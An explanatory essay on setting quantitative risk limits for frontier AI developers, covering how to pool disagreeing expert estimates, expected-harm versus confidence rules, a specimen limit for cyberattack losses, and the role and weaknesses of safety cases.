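In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer object to capability thresholds that don't state how much risk remains. Their example is Anthropic's decision to leave highly persuasive AI out of an earlier policy because the danger was not well enough understood. They would accept leaving out a risk if there were an argument that it is below a stated percentage, but not because it is poorly understood. They want developers to publish estimates for every source of risk, including sources nobody has thought of.

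Any figure for unknown dangers will be a guess, but Collman and colleagues reply that publishing it would let others criticise it. Small incidents could also partly check the figure. If four of the next ten happened in ways the developer's risk model had left out, a figure of zero for unlisted dangers would be hard to defend.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends classifying AI systems by expected harm where analysts can estimate it, and suggests that they can for cyber risk. Where they can't, it recommends classifying systems by how much of a harmful scenario has already come true, with capability thresholds as the last resort. This seems sensible, since a usable estimate for cybercrime is worth using even if the estimate for biology is poor.

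Bans are another way to manage without a probability. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed five industries and found that all of them combine probability estimates with fixed requirements. An airliner must be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. The US Navy's submarine safety programme certifies hulls only on evidence that inspectors can verify, such as measurements and tests, which excludes probability estimates.

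Touzet and colleagues argue that the probability of the gravest AI harms "must be zero", and that developers should have to prove it. They acknowledge that nobody can do this for current models. Developers train these models instead of designing them part by part, so engineers cannot list every way a model might fail. Even a mathematical proof would depend on assumptions that could be wrong.

Banning particular actions is more practical than banning outcomes, because inspectors could check compliance without estimating any probability. For example, a regulator could forbid developers from publishing the weights of any model that has completed the simulated attack, or from letting an agent make irreversible payments. But someone would still have to decide which actions are dangerous enough to ban, which requires at least a rough estimate of the risk.

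### When two experts disagree

Suppose the limit on the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%. One expert puts the chance at 1 in 100,000, another puts it at 1 in 100, and the regulator trusts them equally. The model fails if the regulator uses the average of the two estimates, which is about 0.5%, but passes if it uses the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is about 0.03%.

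The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the experts is right and nobody knows which. The geometric mean makes more sense if both are estimating the same quantity and are equally likely to be too high or too low by a given factor. Even then, it gives a middle estimate that understates the average risk, because a true risk 30 times higher would raise the average far more than one 30 times lower would reduce it.

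The geometric mean is also easier to manipulate. If the optimist said one in a billion instead, it would fall to 0.0003%, while the average would stay at 0.5%. A single answer of zero would bring it to zero, whatever the other experts said. The average can be pulled up instead, since one expert in ten who says 1% can bring it to the limit even if the other nine say zero. For a limit on catastrophe, overestimating the risk seems better than underestimating it.

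Before pooling the estimates, analysts should find out why they differ by a factor of 1,000. Perhaps both experts think the risk is 1% if criminals steal the model and 0.001% if they do not, and they disagree only about whether a theft will happen. The model then meets the limit if the chance of theft is below about 10%. Security specialists can investigate the chance of theft, but no one can directly test either expert's overall figure.

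Koessler and colleagues suggest having different people estimate each step of an attack, so that nobody can aim for a convenient total. This can understate the risk when experts disagree about how much AI helps. Suppose half of them give each of five steps a 5% chance of success and the other half give each step 40%. The average of their totals is 0.51%, which exceeds the 0.1% limit. If analysts average each step first, they get 22.5% per step and a total of 0.06%, which is below the limit. It is safer to have each expert estimate the whole chain, and to guard against bias by choosing experts who are independent of the developer.

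### Limiting the average or requiring confidence

Instead of limiting the average, a regulator could require 90% confidence that the risk is below 0.1%. The two rules can give opposite results:

| What the experts collectively believe | Average risk | Confidence that risk is below 0.1% | Limit on the average | 90% confidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance it is 0.001%, 50% chance it is 1% | 0.5% | 50% | Fail | Fail |
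| 95% chance it is 0.001%, 5% chance it is 10% | 0.5% | 95% | Fail | Pass |
| 80% chance it is 0.02%, 20% chance it is 0.2% | 0.056% | 80% | Pass | Fail |

Like value at risk, the confidence rule doesn't account for how large the risk is beyond its cutoff. In the second row, it leaves out a one-in-twenty chance that the yearly risk is 10%. The average is the better main test because it includes that possibility. Confidence requirements are more useful for individual measurements, such as how often a model completes a simulated attack, because developers can narrow the uncertainty by running more tests.

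Whichever rule applies, the developer should publish the spread of the experts' estimates as well as the result. According to Touzet and colleagues, the most informative format is a family of risk curves, which shows how much the experts differ at each level of loss.

### A specimen limit

The following limit covers one kind of harm in full. The figures are placeholders, and a legislature or regulator would have to choose the real ones.

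| Element | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Harm | Losses to the public from cyberattacks that used the developer's models, beyond what attackers could have done with the tools of 2021 |
| Unit | US dollars at 2026 prices, with a separate limit for deaths |
| Period | Access during one calendar year, counting the resulting harm whenever it happens |
| Scope | All the developer's models together, including internal use and stolen or published weights |
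| Measure and level | Expected harm of at most $1 billion and 99.9% ES of at most $100 billion, both calculated on the added harm alone |
| Pooling rule | Ten independent experts each give a full loss distribution, and analysts average the probabilities with equal weights before calculating either measure |
| Evidence | A published risk model, test results with upper confidence bounds, the largest loss considered, and allowances for unlisted dangers and flawed reasoning |
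| Refutation | Dangerous answers more than ten times as common as forecast, near misses at any step above the forecast's 99th percentile, or attacks that cost more than $100 billion in total |
| Consequence | Within seven days, the developer restricts the models to vetted users, and it needs the regulator's permission to widen access again |

OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons already uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. A fixed baseline prevents a developer from excusing its model by pointing to equally dangerous rivals. Koessler and colleagues warn that without one, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. They also point out that a twelve-month limit could miss a weapon that takes several years to build, so the specimen counts later harm.

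The scope covers all the developer's models because a limit on each one would let the total risk grow with every release. For rocket launches, US regulators replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which kept the overall level of risk about the same.

Several things could refute the estimate, although a year without a catastrophe would not confirm it. If expected harm is at most $1 billion, the chance of losing $100 billion or more is at most 1%, whatever the loss distribution, so a loss that large would count against the estimate. Near misses would provide evidence much sooner. If the forecast is correct, checking five steps would produce a false alarm in at most about 5% of years.

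Suppose nine of the ten experts put the chance of a $1 trillion attack at 1 in 100,000, the tenth puts it at 1 in 1,000, and all of them expect no other losses. Their average estimate is 0.0109%, which gives an expected harm of $109 million and a 99.9% ES of $109 billion. The developer meets the limit on expected harm but slightly exceeds the limit on ES. If vetting users would halve every expert's estimate, the ES would fall to about $55 billion and the developer would meet both limits.

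### The specimen limit in a safety case

A safety case usually consists of claims, arguments and evidence. For the specimen limit, they could be:

- **Claim:** over the coming year, the developer's models will stay within both limits on added harm from cyberattacks.
- **Argument:** the risk model covers the main routes to harm, each estimate in it is sound, and the total includes allowances for other routes and for mistakes in the argument itself.
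- **Evidence:** simulated attacks, attempts to get past the vetting, incident records, the experts' distributions and the results of earlier forecasts.

Ord and colleagues' formula implies that the allowance for mistakes in the argument can determine whether a developer meets the ES limit. Suppose the yearly chance of a $1 trillion attack is 3 in 100,000 according to the argument, but would be 1 in 500 if the argument had a serious flaw. The developer then meets the limit only if the chance of such a flaw is below about 3.5%.

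That is a demanding standard for a long argument. If the case requires ten independent sub-claims to all be true, each needs about 99.6% confidence. Touzet and colleagues report that researchers who put probabilities on safety-case claims have run into this problem, and that simple ways of combining the probabilities often assume independence without good reason. If each sub-claim had 95% confidence and all ten were independent, confidence in the whole case would be 60%. Without assuming independence, it could be anywhere from 50% to 95%, depending on whether the same mistakes would undermine several claims at once.

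Confidence in a safety case is also different from the level of risk. A 40% chance that an argument contains an error does not imply a 40% chance that the system will cause a catastrophe, because most errors may be harmless. Reviewers therefore need a separate estimate of how dangerous the system would be if the argument failed.

A risk model helps answer that question, and Touzet and colleagues argue that a safety case cannot replace one. Someone writing a safety case looks for enough evidence to support a conclusion, whereas a risk modeller tries to map the ways harm could happen. Safety case writers also often replace a claim they cannot test with a related one they can. A developer might want to show that its model cannot help criminals shut down a hospital, but only show that the model fails to carry out a simulated attack on an office network. Readers can then find the argument convincing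 and never consider the routes to harm that it left out.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whose criticism Touzet and colleagues cite, recommends trying to show that the system is unsafe. Risk modellers can also overlook ways a system might cause harm, and Touzet and colleagues accept that nobody can list them all for a general-purpose AI system. The specimen therefore requires an explicit allowance for unlisted dangers.

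Even a careful safety case does little good if the person who approves the release does not understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that time pressure and AI-written documents make poor understanding more likely. They propose that decision-makers sign a statement of what they do and do not understand about the decision, the system and the safety argument, and whether the gaps matter.

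Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They designed tests of whether a decision-maker can explain the argument, challenge it and predict what would happen if something changed, but have not yet tried these tests on anyone. For the specimen limit, a reviewer could ask the executive in charge what would happen to the ES if twice as many attackers got past the vetting. If the total risk comes from a single kind of rare attack and is proportional to the number of attackers, the ES would double, and an executive who passed with an ES of $55 billion should know that doubling it would break the limit.
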